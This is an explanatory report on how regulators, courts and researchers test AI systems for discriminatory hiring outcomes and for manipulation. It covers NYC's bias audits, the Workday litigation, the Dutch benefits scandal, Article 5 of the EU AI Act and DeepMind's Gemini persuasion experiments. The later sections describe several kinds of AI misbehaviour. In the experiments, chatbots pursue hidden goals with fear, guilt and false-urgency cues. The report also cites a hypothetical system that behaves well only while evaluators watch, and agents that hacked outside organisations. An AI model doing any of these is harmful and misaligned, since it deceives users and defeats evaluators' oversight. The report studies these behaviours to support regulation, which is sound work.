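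Groups defined by several traits, such as Asian women over 50, are often very small. If a tool selects 12 of 30 such applicants, the selection rate is 40 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly 22 to 58 per cent. If the comparison group's rate is 50 per cent, the true impact ratio could be from about 0.45 to 1.15. An auditor can pool several years of data to narrow the range, but the provider may have changed the software during that time.

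Language models are also hard to test for bias because they have no single task on which to count errors. Many bias benchmarks ask for a short answer to an artificial prompt, such as which pronoun goes with "nurse". In *Bias in Language Models*, Kristian Lum and colleagues (2025) compared these benchmark scores with bias in longer, more realistic outputs, including bedtime stories and exercises for English learners, and found no significant correlation. The model that scored as least biased on the short test was the least biased in realistic use no more often than chance would predict.

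Hiring prompts show the same weakness. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (2025), Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks gave models CVs to assess and varied the names to suggest a candidate's race and sex. Instructions not to discriminate worked in simple prompts. But when the researchers added realistic details, such as a company description and a rule to interview only the best candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 per cent, mostly in favour of black and female candidates. A provider that tested only the simple prompt would have reported almost no bias. Newer models have since replaced the ones used in both studies, so the numbers may be out of date, but the comparison of short tests with realistic ones can be repeated on any model.

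### The draft bias standard

The European standard prEN 18283, on managing bias in AI systems, is meant to guide providers through these choices. DIN's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a catalogue entry from the German standards body, lists a draft dated November 2026. The draft covers bias in the data that providers use to build or assess a system, and bias from the algorithm's design.

According to that entry, the scope includes "bias unwanted by the AI Provider and AI Deployer according to their specification". It is sensible to start from a specification, since a tool for selecting firefighters should favour people strong enough for the job. But an employer could specify that it wants candidates without career gaps, which would exclude many mothers, and the bias against them would not count as unwanted in this sense. The word "includes" leaves room for other kinds of bias, and discrimination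 law applies whatever the specification contains. Still, the wording leaves much for the provider to decide, as the risk management draft does.

Davis and Schmidt (2025), in *Standardised bias?*, explain why the drafters might prefer such a formula. Standards committees work by consensus, and specialists do not agree on what bias is. An earlier technical specification, which CEN and CENELEC adopted from the international standards body ISO, does not address the question directly. Davis and Schmidt think the European text risks being too vague to guide anyone or too rigid for the variety of systems it covers. In January 2025 the European Commission told the standards bodies to bring in expertise on fundamental rights. That should improve the advice, but experts in discrimination law are unlikely to supply a single ratio, because their own field does not rely on one.

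Whatever measure a provider chooses, it needs to know which applicants belong to which group. EU data protection law tightly restricts the use of data on ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, though not on age or sex. The AI Act originally made an exception only for providers checking high-risk systems for bias. The 2026 amendments extend the exception to other AI systems and models under certain conditions. According to Orrick's summary, the processing must be strictly necessary, and a company must first consider whether non-sensitive or synthetic data would do. It must also pseudonymise the data (replace names with codes), control who sees them, limit their transfer to others and delete them in good time.

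Synthetic data can reveal some bias. A tester can invent two identical CVs, change the name on one and see whether the scores differ. But invented applicants can't show who applies, or how many real candidates from each group the tool rejects. A company needs real people's data to find that out. The exception lets it use such data but gives no one a reason to supply them.

### New York's mandatory audits

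New York City's Local Law 144 is the most informative trial so far of compulsory bias testing. Since July 2023, it has barred employers from using an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless the tool has had a bias audit in the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces these duties, sets them out in *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

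The auditor must be independent, and must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The requirement does not cover age or disability. For a tool that selects candidates, the ratio compares selection rates. For a tool that scores them, it compares the share of each group that scores above the median, which can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply, half of each group scores above the median, and the employer interviews the top 100, of whom 70 are men. The official ratio is 1, but the ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.43.

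The law sets no pass mark, so an employer may publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool, subject to ordinary discrimination law. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules mostly let the auditor decide how to gain access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, counts for more than any other factor, or overrules a human conclusion. Employers judge for themselves whether their use of a tool meets one of these conditions, and two firms with identical software can reach opposite answers. An outsider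 who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer has no such tool, considers it exempt, or has hidden a bad result.

Employers also have a financial reason not to publish their audits. *Null Compliance* puts the maximum fine at $547,500 a year, but a published audit might supply the evidence for a discrimination suit, which can cost far more. That may be why the published results look so good. Of the 386 impact ratios in the first 13 distinct reports, 96 per cent were above 0.8.

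Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits and found that 53 per cent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier figure, which counts individual ratios rather than audits. The thirteen earlier reports contained 386 ratios, or about 30 each. If each ratio independently had a 4 per cent chance of falling below 0.8, about 70 per cent of reports would contain at least one that did. So an employer can truthfully say that nearly all its ratios were fine while a critic truthfully says that most audits found a problem. The low ratios all came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together, and none from comparisons by sex alone.

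The data behind the ratios were often poor. An auditor may pool records from many employers that use the same tool, so an employer's published audit may contain few or none of its own applicants. Where there is too little real data, the auditor may use test data, and Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose scores came from a random number generator. Random scores will nearly always show equal treatment. In 83 per cent of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants. Where the number of these applicants was known, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of them had belonged to the group in question, and 28 per cent could have been if they had resembled the other applicants. The law also lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2 per cent of the data, and these were often Native Americans and Pacific Islanders.

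Enforcement was weaker still. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged it ineffective. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller's staff made test complaints to the city's hotline, and three-quarters of the calls never reached the department. The department had found one problem in its review of the published audits of 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

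Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the hotline told one caller to complain to the employer. Their firm, DCI Consulting, carries out many of these audits itself. The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's thirteen recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to study why so few people complain, to look for violations without a complaint, or to fully investigate the 17 that the Comptroller had identified. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it could and seldom did.

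Auditors had little trouble dividing one selection rate by another, though some used the wrong comparison group and published ratios above 1. The system failed mainly in determining who had to be tested, whose data to use, and whether anyone would check. A European provider that assesses its own hiring tool will face the same temptations, although the AI Act removes much of the discretion over scope by listing hiring as high-risk. Nobody can say whether Local Law 144 reduced discrimination, because there are no comparable figures from before the law or from employers it doesn't cover. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) requires a study of how such tools affect employees.

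### How courts establish discrimination

Courts have decided discrimination cases for half a century without a technical pass mark. They distinguish direct discrimination, where someone treats a person worse because of a protected trait, from indirect discrimination (called disparate impact in American law), where a neutral-looking rule puts a group at a disadvantage without good reason. A minimum height for police officers is the textbook example of indirect discrimination, since it excludes more women than men.

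The main legal device for proving discrimination is a shift in the burden of proof. In EU law, a claimant must establish facts from which a court may presume discrimination, and the defendant must then prove that there was none. The European Court of Justice applied this to an opaque system as early as 1989, in a case about the Danish company Danfoss. Women there earned less than men on average, and nobody outside management could work out how the company set individual pay. The Court ruled that where a pay system totally lacks transparency and women's average pay is lower than men's across a fairly large number of employees, the employer must show that the system does not discriminate. Opacity therefore counts against the party that controls the system, whereas in a conformity assessment it makes faults harder to find.

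In the United States, an employer whose practice has a disparate impact by race or sex must show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. The employer can still lose if the claimant identifies an equally effective alternative with less disparate impact. These requirements resemble the European proportionality test, and a judge can apply them to one employer without setting a ratio for all employers.

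Claimants and researchers also use paired tests, in which they send out applications that differ only in the trait of interest. Patrick Kline, Evan Rose and Christopher Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to more than 100 of the largest American companies. Distinctively black names reduced the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points. No rejected applicant could have detected a gap of that size from her own experience, but the researchers could, and they also showed that a minority of companies accounted for much of it. Changing a name shows whether an employer or a tool reacts to the name, but not whether it penalises something associated with group membership, such as a postcode or a year away from work.

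Outcome statistics can fill that gap. The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, used a risk profile to choose which students to investigate for falsely claiming to live away from home. The profile used type of education, age and distance from the parents' address, but no information on ethnic background. For *Preventing Prejudice* (2024), the non-profit Algorithm Audit examined the profile and then obtained figures from Statistics Netherlands, which holds data on where people's families come from. DUO had investigated students with a non-European migration background disproportionately often, and the government apologised. Because the statistics office supplied only totals, DUO never had to learn any individual student's background.

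### The Dutch childcare benefits case

An earlier Dutch scandal did far more harm. For years the tax authority's benefits office wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters, often over small errors in their paperwork. It demanded that they repay their childcare benefits in full, which for some meant tens of thousands of euros, and families lost their homes. From 2013 the office used a self-learning model to choose which applications its staff would check by hand. *Xenophobic Machines* (Amnesty International, 2021) describes how the model used whether an applicant was a Dutch citizen as a factor, and how officials who received a high-scoring file were not told why it had scored high.

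The Dutch Data Protection Authority proved its case mostly from files. After examining the office's records and systems, it reported in 2020 that the office had used nationality as an indicator in the risk model without needing to. Officials had also searched for applicants by nationality when they suspected organised fraud, and the office had kept data on Dutch citizens' second nationalities long after it should have deleted it. The authority judged this processing unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax administration €2.75 million in December 2021. It did not have to choose between equalised odds and predictive parity, because the office should not have used nationality data in this way.

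The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, which hears discrimination complaints, used statistics in a preliminary investigation published in 2022. It found that the office had singled out parents of foreign origin for scrutiny more often than other parents. This was enough to presume discrimination. Few parents could have done the statistical work themselves, but a parent who brings a complaint can rely on the presumption, and the office must then prove that it did not discriminate in that parent's case.

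A pre-market assessment might well have caught part of this. Software that helps decide who receives public benefits is now on the AI Act's high-risk list, and an assessor who read the model's list of inputs would have seen nationality. But no test of the model would have exposed the office's policy of reclaiming the whole benefit for a missing signature. That policy caused much of the ruin, and the office applied it to parents of Dutch origin too. A parliamentary committee established those facts by questioning ministers and officials. Its report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, came out in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

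### The Workday litigation

Files are harder for claimants to obtain from a private software company. Derek Mobley applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that use the recruitment platform of Workday, an American software company, and says they rejected him every time. In 2023 he sued Workday itself, alleging that its AI tools discriminate by race, age and disability. One tool, Candidate Skills Match, compares an application with the job advertisement and reports the match to the employer as strong, good, fair or low.

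*Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) lists three things Mobley must do to prove his age claim: show a significant disparate impact on older applicants, identify the practice responsible, and show that the practice caused the disparity. Judge Rita Lin allowed him to invite other applicants over forty to join. Workday had objected that employers use its features in different ways and that applicants differ in their qualifications. Lin answered that all the applicants share the question of whether the system has a disparate impact on people over forty. At that stage she only had to find the allegations plausible, and the immediate effect of her order was to have other applicants notified of the case.

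On 22 June 2026 (Hoff, 2026, *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*), the court also let claims under California law proceed, because the plaintiffs allege that Workday runs the tools from its headquarters there. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that a company acting as an employer's agent can be directly liable under that law. The court also let one plaintiff argue that the software infers illness from signs such as gaps in employment. It dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had added it too late.

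Federal support for such cases has weakened. The EEOC backed Mobley early on, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered it and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact in civil rights enforcement, as Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* reports. Private claimants can still rely on the theory, though Workday argues that job applicants cannot use it for age claims. HR Dive notes that two federal appeals courts outside California have taken the same position.

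More than 15,000 people have joined the age claim. On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up that group and to refuse the plaintiffs' request for nationwide classes covering race, sex, age and disability. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) sets out the company's arguments, which focus on the weak points in the statistical evidence. The company says there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people who joined. The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data from Workday and others contain no ages, and gave no opinion on causation. Applicants report the same results, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had switched on one of the disputed features and from nearly 500 that had not.

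The last argument is weaker than it looks. If 2 per cent of older applicants get an interview without the tool and 1 per cent with it, the tool has halved their chances, yet almost everyone in both groups will report a rejection. A more useful study would compare interview rates by age at the same employer before and after it switched the feature on, and check the result against similar employers that never did. Graduation dates on CVs could be used to estimate missing ages. The study would need records from both Workday and its customers, which a court can order them to disclose but an outside researcher could only request.

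No court has yet ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the group, applicants will have to pursue their claims individually, and few could pay for a statistical study that costs more than the job was worth.

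## Manipulation: the legal definition and the experiments

A manipulation claim depends on comparing what a person did after talking to a chatbot with what they would have done without it, whereas a discrimination claim can start from two selection rates. Nobody can observe what the person would have done, which researchers call the counterfactual. Testers also have to decide which kinds of influence count as manipulation, and even a single sentence can be hard to classify.

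### The same warning from a clinic and a shop

An eye clinic's chatbot might send the message "If you don't treat this, you could go blind" to a glaucoma patient who keeps forgetting her eye drops. The warning is true of her condition, and she can check it with her doctor. An online shop's chatbot that has been instructed to sell vitamins might send the same message to a man who has mentioned that his eyes get tired. Nothing suggests that he has an eye disease, the vitamins would not cure one, and he doesn't know that the chatbot has been instructed to sell them.

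A program that scores only the text would give both messages the same mark. To tell them apart, a tester needs to know something about the listener's health and the purpose behind the message.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing what a person believes or does. Rational persuasion offers facts and reasons and leaves the person free to weigh them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens that reasoning, for instance by exploiting a known bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately causes a false belief, as when the shop's chatbot claims to have spotted glaucoma in the man's photograph.

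Coercion and nudging also differ from manipulation. Coercion takes options away. An employer who threatens to dismiss the man unless he buys the vitamins coerces him without tricking him. Nudging changes how options are arranged, as when a pharmacy lists eye tests first on its booking page.

Fear does not determine whether a message is manipulative. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026), Google DeepMind's own account of the study, contrasts a model that gives facts for a healthcare decision with one that uses fear to push a person into a bad decision. But the clinic's warning both gives a fact and frightens the patient, and most doctors would probably send it.

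Process harm is the wrong done by an attempt to manipulate someone, whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm is the damage that follows when someone's beliefs, behaviour or health change for the worse. If the man ignores the shop's message, he has suffered only process harm. If he spends his rent money on vitamins, he has suffered both. If the clinic's patient reacts badly to her eye drops, that is a bad outcome that manipulation did not cause.

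Akbulut and colleagues measure the two harms separately. Their proxy for process harm is propensity, or how often a model uses manipulative techniques. Their proxy for outcome harm is efficacy, or how far contact with the model changes what people believe or do.

### What Article 5 requires

The AI Act bans manipulation only where it causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. Article 5(1)(a) applies when a company sells, supplies or uses an AI system and all the elements below are present.

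| Element | Possible evidence | Does proof need a counterfactual? |
|---|---|---|
| A subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique | Transcripts, design documents, the company's instructions to the model | No |
| The objective or the effect of materially distorting behaviour | Design documents for the objective; a comparison of people with and without the system for the effect | Only for the effect |
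| An appreciably impaired ability to make an informed decision | What users understood about their options and the risks | Yes, because they might have misunderstood anyway |
| A decision the person would not otherwise have taken | A comparison of people with and without the system | Yes, by definition |
| Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely | Medical and financial records, expert opinion | Yes, because the harm might have come anyway |

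In the vitamin case, the transcript would show the baseless warning, and the shop's instructions would show the aim. An authority would still have to ask whether the man would have bought the vitamins after seeing an ordinary advertisement, and whether he would have fallen behind on his rent anyway.

The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) make these questions easier to answer. The guidelines are not binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but national regulators will probably rely on them. The Commission borrows from consumer law, under which an authority need only show that a practice is likely to affect an average consumer, someone reasonably well informed and observant, and not that it changed anyone's decision. The Commission adds that this is not a statistical test, so nobody has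 to show that a given percentage of people were misled. Where the manipulation is tailored to one person, the authority can consider the likely effect on that person instead.

A regulator can therefore rely on a reasoned judgement about a typical person instead of a fact it cannot observe. This makes the ban enforceable but gives laboratories no figure to test against. The Commission also wants the ban read narrowly because breaches carry the Act's highest fines, up to €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide turnover.

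The Commission reads the word "purposefully" broadly, so the ban can apply even if no human intended the manipulation. For example, a model may learn to manipulate from its training data, or from training that rewards answers people rate highly. But the Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", provided the company took suitable precautions against any significant harm that was reasonably likely. An auditor can examine the suitability of these precautions without measuring any user's beliefs.

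One of the Commission's examples of a deceptive technique is an AI system that detects when evaluators are examining it, suspends its bad behaviour and resumes it afterwards. Such a system could pass a test before sale and still break the law.

Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, such as extreme poverty. It does not require the system to impair the person's ability to decide, since the law treats these people as already less able to protect themselves. It still requires materially distorted behaviour and significant harm, so most of the counterfactual questions remain. Loneliness does not count as a vulnerability here, because anyone can be lonely, though exploiting it may fall under Article 5(1)(a).

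Article 5's newer ban on sexual images made without consent does not raise those questions, because the wording that Jarovsky (2026) reproduces in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* contains nothing about altered decisions or resulting damage.

### Psychological harm and lawful persuasion

The Commission accepts that psychological harm can be significant enough for the ban to apply. It notes that such harm is harder to measure than physical harm and may build up over time without being obvious at first. Authorities should consider how severe the harm is, how long it lasts, whether it can be reversed, how many people it affects and how vulnerable they are. Small effects can matter if they happen often.

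However, the guidelines also require the effect on individuals to be material and significant in every case. This excludes some diffuse harm. If a chatbot persuaded ten million people to waste €3 each, the total loss would be €30 million, but each person's loss would be hard to call significant. Consumer law, which has no such threshold, might still apply.

Two of the Commission's examples are companion apps. The first illustrates the harm the ban is meant to prevent: its human-like features and emotional cues make users emotionally dependent, which can lead to suicidal behaviour. The second is also human-like and keeps users engaged, but the Commission places it outside the ban because it is not reasonably likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. Because the two apps could have nearly the same design, an assessor must predict a new app's effect on users to decide which example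 it resembles, but the test was supposed to establish that effect.

The cause of harm is also hard to isolate. The Commission does not hold a provider responsible for harm from outside events that the provider could not reasonably foresee, such as depression brought on by trouble in a user's personal life. But people in trouble may be the most likely to spend their evenings talking to a chatbot, and a record of their worsening mood does not show how much of the decline the conversations caused.

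The ban does not cover lawful persuasion. In the Commission's account, lawful persuaders are open about their aims, give accurate information and leave people able to evaluate it, and they may appeal to emotion as well as reason. Consent also matters, so software that teaches a language through subliminal techniques is not manipulative if learners know about the techniques and freely agree to them. Ordinary advertising is not manipulative in itself, even when AI personalises it.

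Covert influence can also be lawful because it causes no significant harm. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, and concludes that the temporary discomfort is not significant harm. Under Akbulut and colleagues' definition, the same chatbot would probably cause process harm, at least if users had not agreed to the method. A researcher who counts manipulative techniques and a regulator who applies Article 5 can therefore correctly reach opposite conclusions about the same product.

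### Manipulation in the Code of Practice

The duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models concern what a model could do to society, and they apply before any particular person has been harmed. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that every signatory must assess, along with weapons of mass destruction, loss of human control and cyberattacks. Harmful manipulation here means the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions.

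The vitamin seller's dealings with one customer hardly fit that definition, though the same sales method used on millions of people might. The Code separately mentions public mental health among the examples that companies should draw on when they look for other risks.

Signatories to the Code must run evaluations that are accurate in the test setting (internal validity), predictive of the model's behaviour in the real world (external validity) and reproducible. They should normally also bring in independent evaluators. A product laboratory would expect much the same. But this definition of external validity concerns the model's behaviour, and manipulation also depends on how people respond. A test could therefore predict a model's output exactly without showing whether anyone would believe it.

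The Code also treats at least 20 business days as suitable for most evaluations. That is long enough to collect thousands of conversations but too short to observe harm that builds up over a year. Each company also sets its own criteria for acceptable risk, much as the draft standard on risk management allows.

Critics have called the category vague. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, commented on an earlier draft in its *EU AI Act*. It argued that cyberattacks were by far the most concrete of the four risks, and that assessing the other three was an "impossible challenge" for open developers. EPD, a network that supports democracy, accepts in its *Democracy and Electoral Processes GPAI comment* (2025) that threats to democratic processes belong under manipulation, but finds the wording too abstract to act on. It wants the Code to name specific threats, such as voter suppression.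 That would help testers, who can count how often a model agrees to write false polling-station notices.

The signatories are still working out what to test. At the third meeting of their taskforce, they discussed how to define realistic scenarios in which chatbots, apps or mass-produced content might manipulate people, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that participants at the fourth meeting, in July 2026, considered how data on real-world use could complement evaluations before release.

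Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, as Stan (2026) explains in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it named harmful manipulation among the risks it was targeting, McNeil (2026) reported in *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. However, the first investigation to test the new rules is about OpenAI and Anthropic agents that hacked outside organisations, rather than manipulation, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

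National authorities, rather than the Commission's model team, are mainly responsible for enforcing Article 5, and anyone can complain to them. No comparably prominent case of manipulation appears to have emerged so far. A person manipulated by a chatbot may never suspect it, whereas a hacked organisation has logs and a date on which the intrusion began.

### Nine experiments with Gemini

Akbulut and colleagues tried to measure both attempts at manipulation and their effects. They tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India.

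Each participant first marked a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the scale measured support for a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance experiments, it measured how the participant would divide a hypothetical sum, $1,000 in the American version, between a steady fund and a riskier one. In the health experiments, it measured preference between two supplements, for example a fast sleeping tablet that leaves some people groggy and a slower one that doesn't. The researchers had invented the funds and the supplements.

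They then assigned people at random to one of these conditions:

- Explicit steering: participants chatted with Gemini for at least five exchanges. Its instructions gave it a hidden goal, such as winning support for the proposal, and told it to use particular manipulative cues.
- Non-explicit steering: Gemini had the same kind of hidden goal, but its instructions did not mention the cues and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone.
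- Control: participants turned over information cards and did not talk to an AI.

The cards also favoured one side, so the control group represented people who had read a short, slanted leaflet rather than people who had seen no persuasive material.

Afterwards participants marked their view again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if the person had started neutral or on the favoured side and then moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. They counted it as flipped if the person had started on the other side and crossed the midpoint. Participants then had two chances to act on their view, the second involving money. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and donate part of a bonus, $3 in the US, to a campaign group. In finance they could ask to see a financial adviser and stake a separate bonus of about $1 on their chosen investments. In health they could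 ask for a consultation and trade some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. At the end the researchers explained the deception and checked that participants had understood.

The percentages below follow from the published counts, with the three countries combined.

| Outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 56% | 55% | 47% |
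| Policy: belief flipped | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| Policy: signed petition | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 49% | 42% | 17% |
| Finance: belief flipped | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: asked for adviser | 20% | 19% | 17% |
| Finance: staked bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Health: belief strengthened | 59% | 50% | 58% |
| Health: belief flipped | 55% | 41% | 46% |
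| Health: asked for adviser | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Health: paid for trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

Akbulut and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which can make an effect look larger than a comparison of percentages would. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not. In finance, 316 people in the explicit group strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. In the control group, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio is 4.76, but the share of people who strengthened their belief was only about three times as large in the explicit group as in the control group.

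Gemini had its largest effects in finance. Both versions had larger effects than the cards on both belief measures and on staking money, but not on asking for an adviser. On public policy, both versions had larger effects than the cards on beliefs and petitions, but the difference in donations was too small to rule out chance.

The health results were weaker and less consistent. Gemini strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards when it wasn't told to manipulate. When it was, it flipped significantly more beliefs than the cards but strengthened about the same number. Neither version had a detectable effect on what people did. Participants found the health chatbot more repetitive and less helpful than the others, and the researchers suspect that Gemini's safeguards on medical topics made its responses stiffer.

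The cards may also explain the result. The health cards were reviews from a focus group, and 58 per cent of their readers strengthened their belief. The finance cards gave analysts' views, and only 17 per cent of their readers did so. Because the study measures the model's effect relative to the cards, a model will look more manipulative if the tester writes less persuasive cards.

These comparisons can estimate how many people in a group would have changed sides if they had read the cards instead of chatting, but not whether a particular person would have. In the finance experiments, 65 of every 100 people who began on the other side and talked to the explicitly steered model changed sides. About 35 would have done so after reading the cards. If the chat kept none of those 35 from changing sides, about 30 of the 65 changed because they chatted instead of reading, but nobody can tell which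 30. A regulator concerned with an average person could use that result, but it would be much less useful to a court deciding whether one investor deserves compensation.

Many participants also seem not to have noticed the covert goal. When people in the policy experiments were asked whether the chatbot's main priority was to help them make the best decision for themselves, their average rating was 3.6 out of 5 without explicit steering and 3.5 with it. User satisfaction surveys would therefore be a poor way to detect this kind of influence.

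### Differences between countries

Results from India differed significantly from those from the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while the UK and US results often did not differ from each other. Indian participants were more likely to commit to action or spend money in the health and policy experiments, but fewer of them strengthened their beliefs. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one country may not hold in another.

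That advice is sensible, but the comparison does not directly show that the model manipulates some nationalities more easily. It pooled all the conditions within each country, and people in one country may sign more petitions whatever they have just read. Showing a difference in susceptibility would require comparing the gap between chat and cards in India with the same gap in Britain. The two groups also considered different policies, with farm subsidies and a minimum wage in India, and high-speed rail and school taxes in Britain.

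### Counting manipulative cues

To measure propensity, the researchers chose eight cues with the help of outside academics:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear, which exaggerate a real danger or invent one
- othering and maligning, which blames or vilifies an out-group
- doubt about the user's environment, such as other people, institutions or the news
- doubt about the user's own perception
- false promises
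- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

Another language model then checked Gemini's replies in the policy experiments for cues. It found at least one in 30.3 per cent of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8 per cent under non-explicit steering.

Even at the lower rate, 37 per cent of five-reply conversations would contain at least one cue if cues appeared independently in each reply. At the higher rate, 84 per cent would. Cues probably cluster in some conversations, which would lower both figures. Still, they appeared often, although the model had instructions not to deceive anyone.

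The extra cues made no significant difference to any outcome on public policy. Akbulut and colleagues infer that a model's propensity does not reliably predict its efficacy, so testers must measure both. A benchmark that counts manipulative phrases would have rated one version more than three times worse than the other, although their effects on people were similar.

The evidence for this is weaker than it first appears. The difference in policy beliefs was not significant, but the published counts are compatible with explicit steering strengthening beliefs in anywhere from about 4 percentage points fewer people than non-explicit steering to 6 points more. The researchers counted cues only in the policy experiments. In health, explicit steering did better than non-explicit steering on both belief measures, and in finance it did better on one of the two. Manipulative instructions therefore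 seem to matter in some subjects, but no one has checked whether cues were the reason.

The researchers also looked at individual cues. People were less likely to move towards the model's position, or act on it, in conversations that contained appeals to fear or guilt. They were more likely to change their beliefs where the model had maligned an out-group or cast doubt on their environment. The researchers did not assign cues at random, so the appeals to fear and guilt may not have caused the resistance. Gemini may have used them when a participant was already resisting. The researchers present these correlations as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons. They also revised the results after finding a data-filtering error.

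The automated judge was right 95 per cent of the time on a validation set of clear examples labelled by academic experts. On a harder set of borderline replies, its accuracy against human labels fell to 57 per cent. When experts labelled a small sample of those replies, their agreement with the judge scored 0.15 on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Their agreement with lay people was slightly worse than chance. The judge may well be closer to the experts than ordinary readers are, but a better program would not solve the problem, because people disagree about what counts as manipulation in borderline cases, which are the ones where a company would contest a finding.

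### Why no trial can test for significant harm

Article 5 concerns significant harm, which researchers cannot ethically try to cause in a trial. They generally need participants' informed consent and must keep risks proportionate to the expected benefits. A manipulation trial has to hide its purpose so that participants aren't on their guard, which makes their consent incomplete. A small deception may be acceptable if researchers fully explain it afterwards, but it would not be acceptable to try to make people suicidal or take their savings to find out whether a chatbot can do it. Cancer patients in drug trials also accept serious risks, but the drug might help them, whereas successful manipulation doesn't benefit the person manipulated.

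That is why DeepMind's participants chose between imaginary supplements and risked a few dollars at most. The researchers treat small harms as an indicator of larger ones. This is reasonable for some decisions, but higher stakes could make people either harder or easier to influence. People may follow a chatbot's advice on a $1 stake because it hardly matters, but think harder about their pension. Or a frightened person with a large debt may be easier to influence than a calm volunteer doing a paid survey. King writes that the company is exploring ethical ways to study higher-stakes situations, such as discussions of deeply held personal beliefs.

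One way to avoid the problem is to use simulated people. The benchmark *CogManip* (2026) tests for emotional coercion and the exploitation of psychological weaknesses over several exchanges, with a language model playing the user so that no real person is harmed. Akbulut and colleagues also generated simulated conversations on public policy. The judge found cues in 64.5 per cent of replies under explicit steering and 22.3 per cent under non-explicit steering, both more than twice the rates with real participants. When the model's instructions were only to help the simulated person decide, the rate was 1.9 per cent.

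The last figure is reassuring about ordinary use, at least on that subject. The others show how much the result depends on who the model is talking to. A simulated user can also say it has changed its mind, but it can't lose savings or suffer psychological harm.

### Benchmarks and persuasion trials

Benchmarks come closest to the kettle test, because anyone can run the same prompts on a new model and compare the scores, at little cost and without risk to participants. DarkBench tests single replies for manipulative design patterns, such as flattering users by agreeing with them or trying to keep them in the conversation. Other benchmarks use longer exchanges to test for deception. Akbulut and colleagues object that manipulation succeeds only if a person responds to it, so a test of the model alone can measure only the attempt.

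Scores for attempted manipulation may not transfer between tasks either. In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) tested six leading models on 13,590 scenarios in six environments, from negotiations to workflows in which the model acts as an agent. They varied the instructions, the incentives and the difficulty of the task. They then ranked the models in each environment by how often the models manipulated, and compared the rankings. The average correlation between environments was 0.055, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

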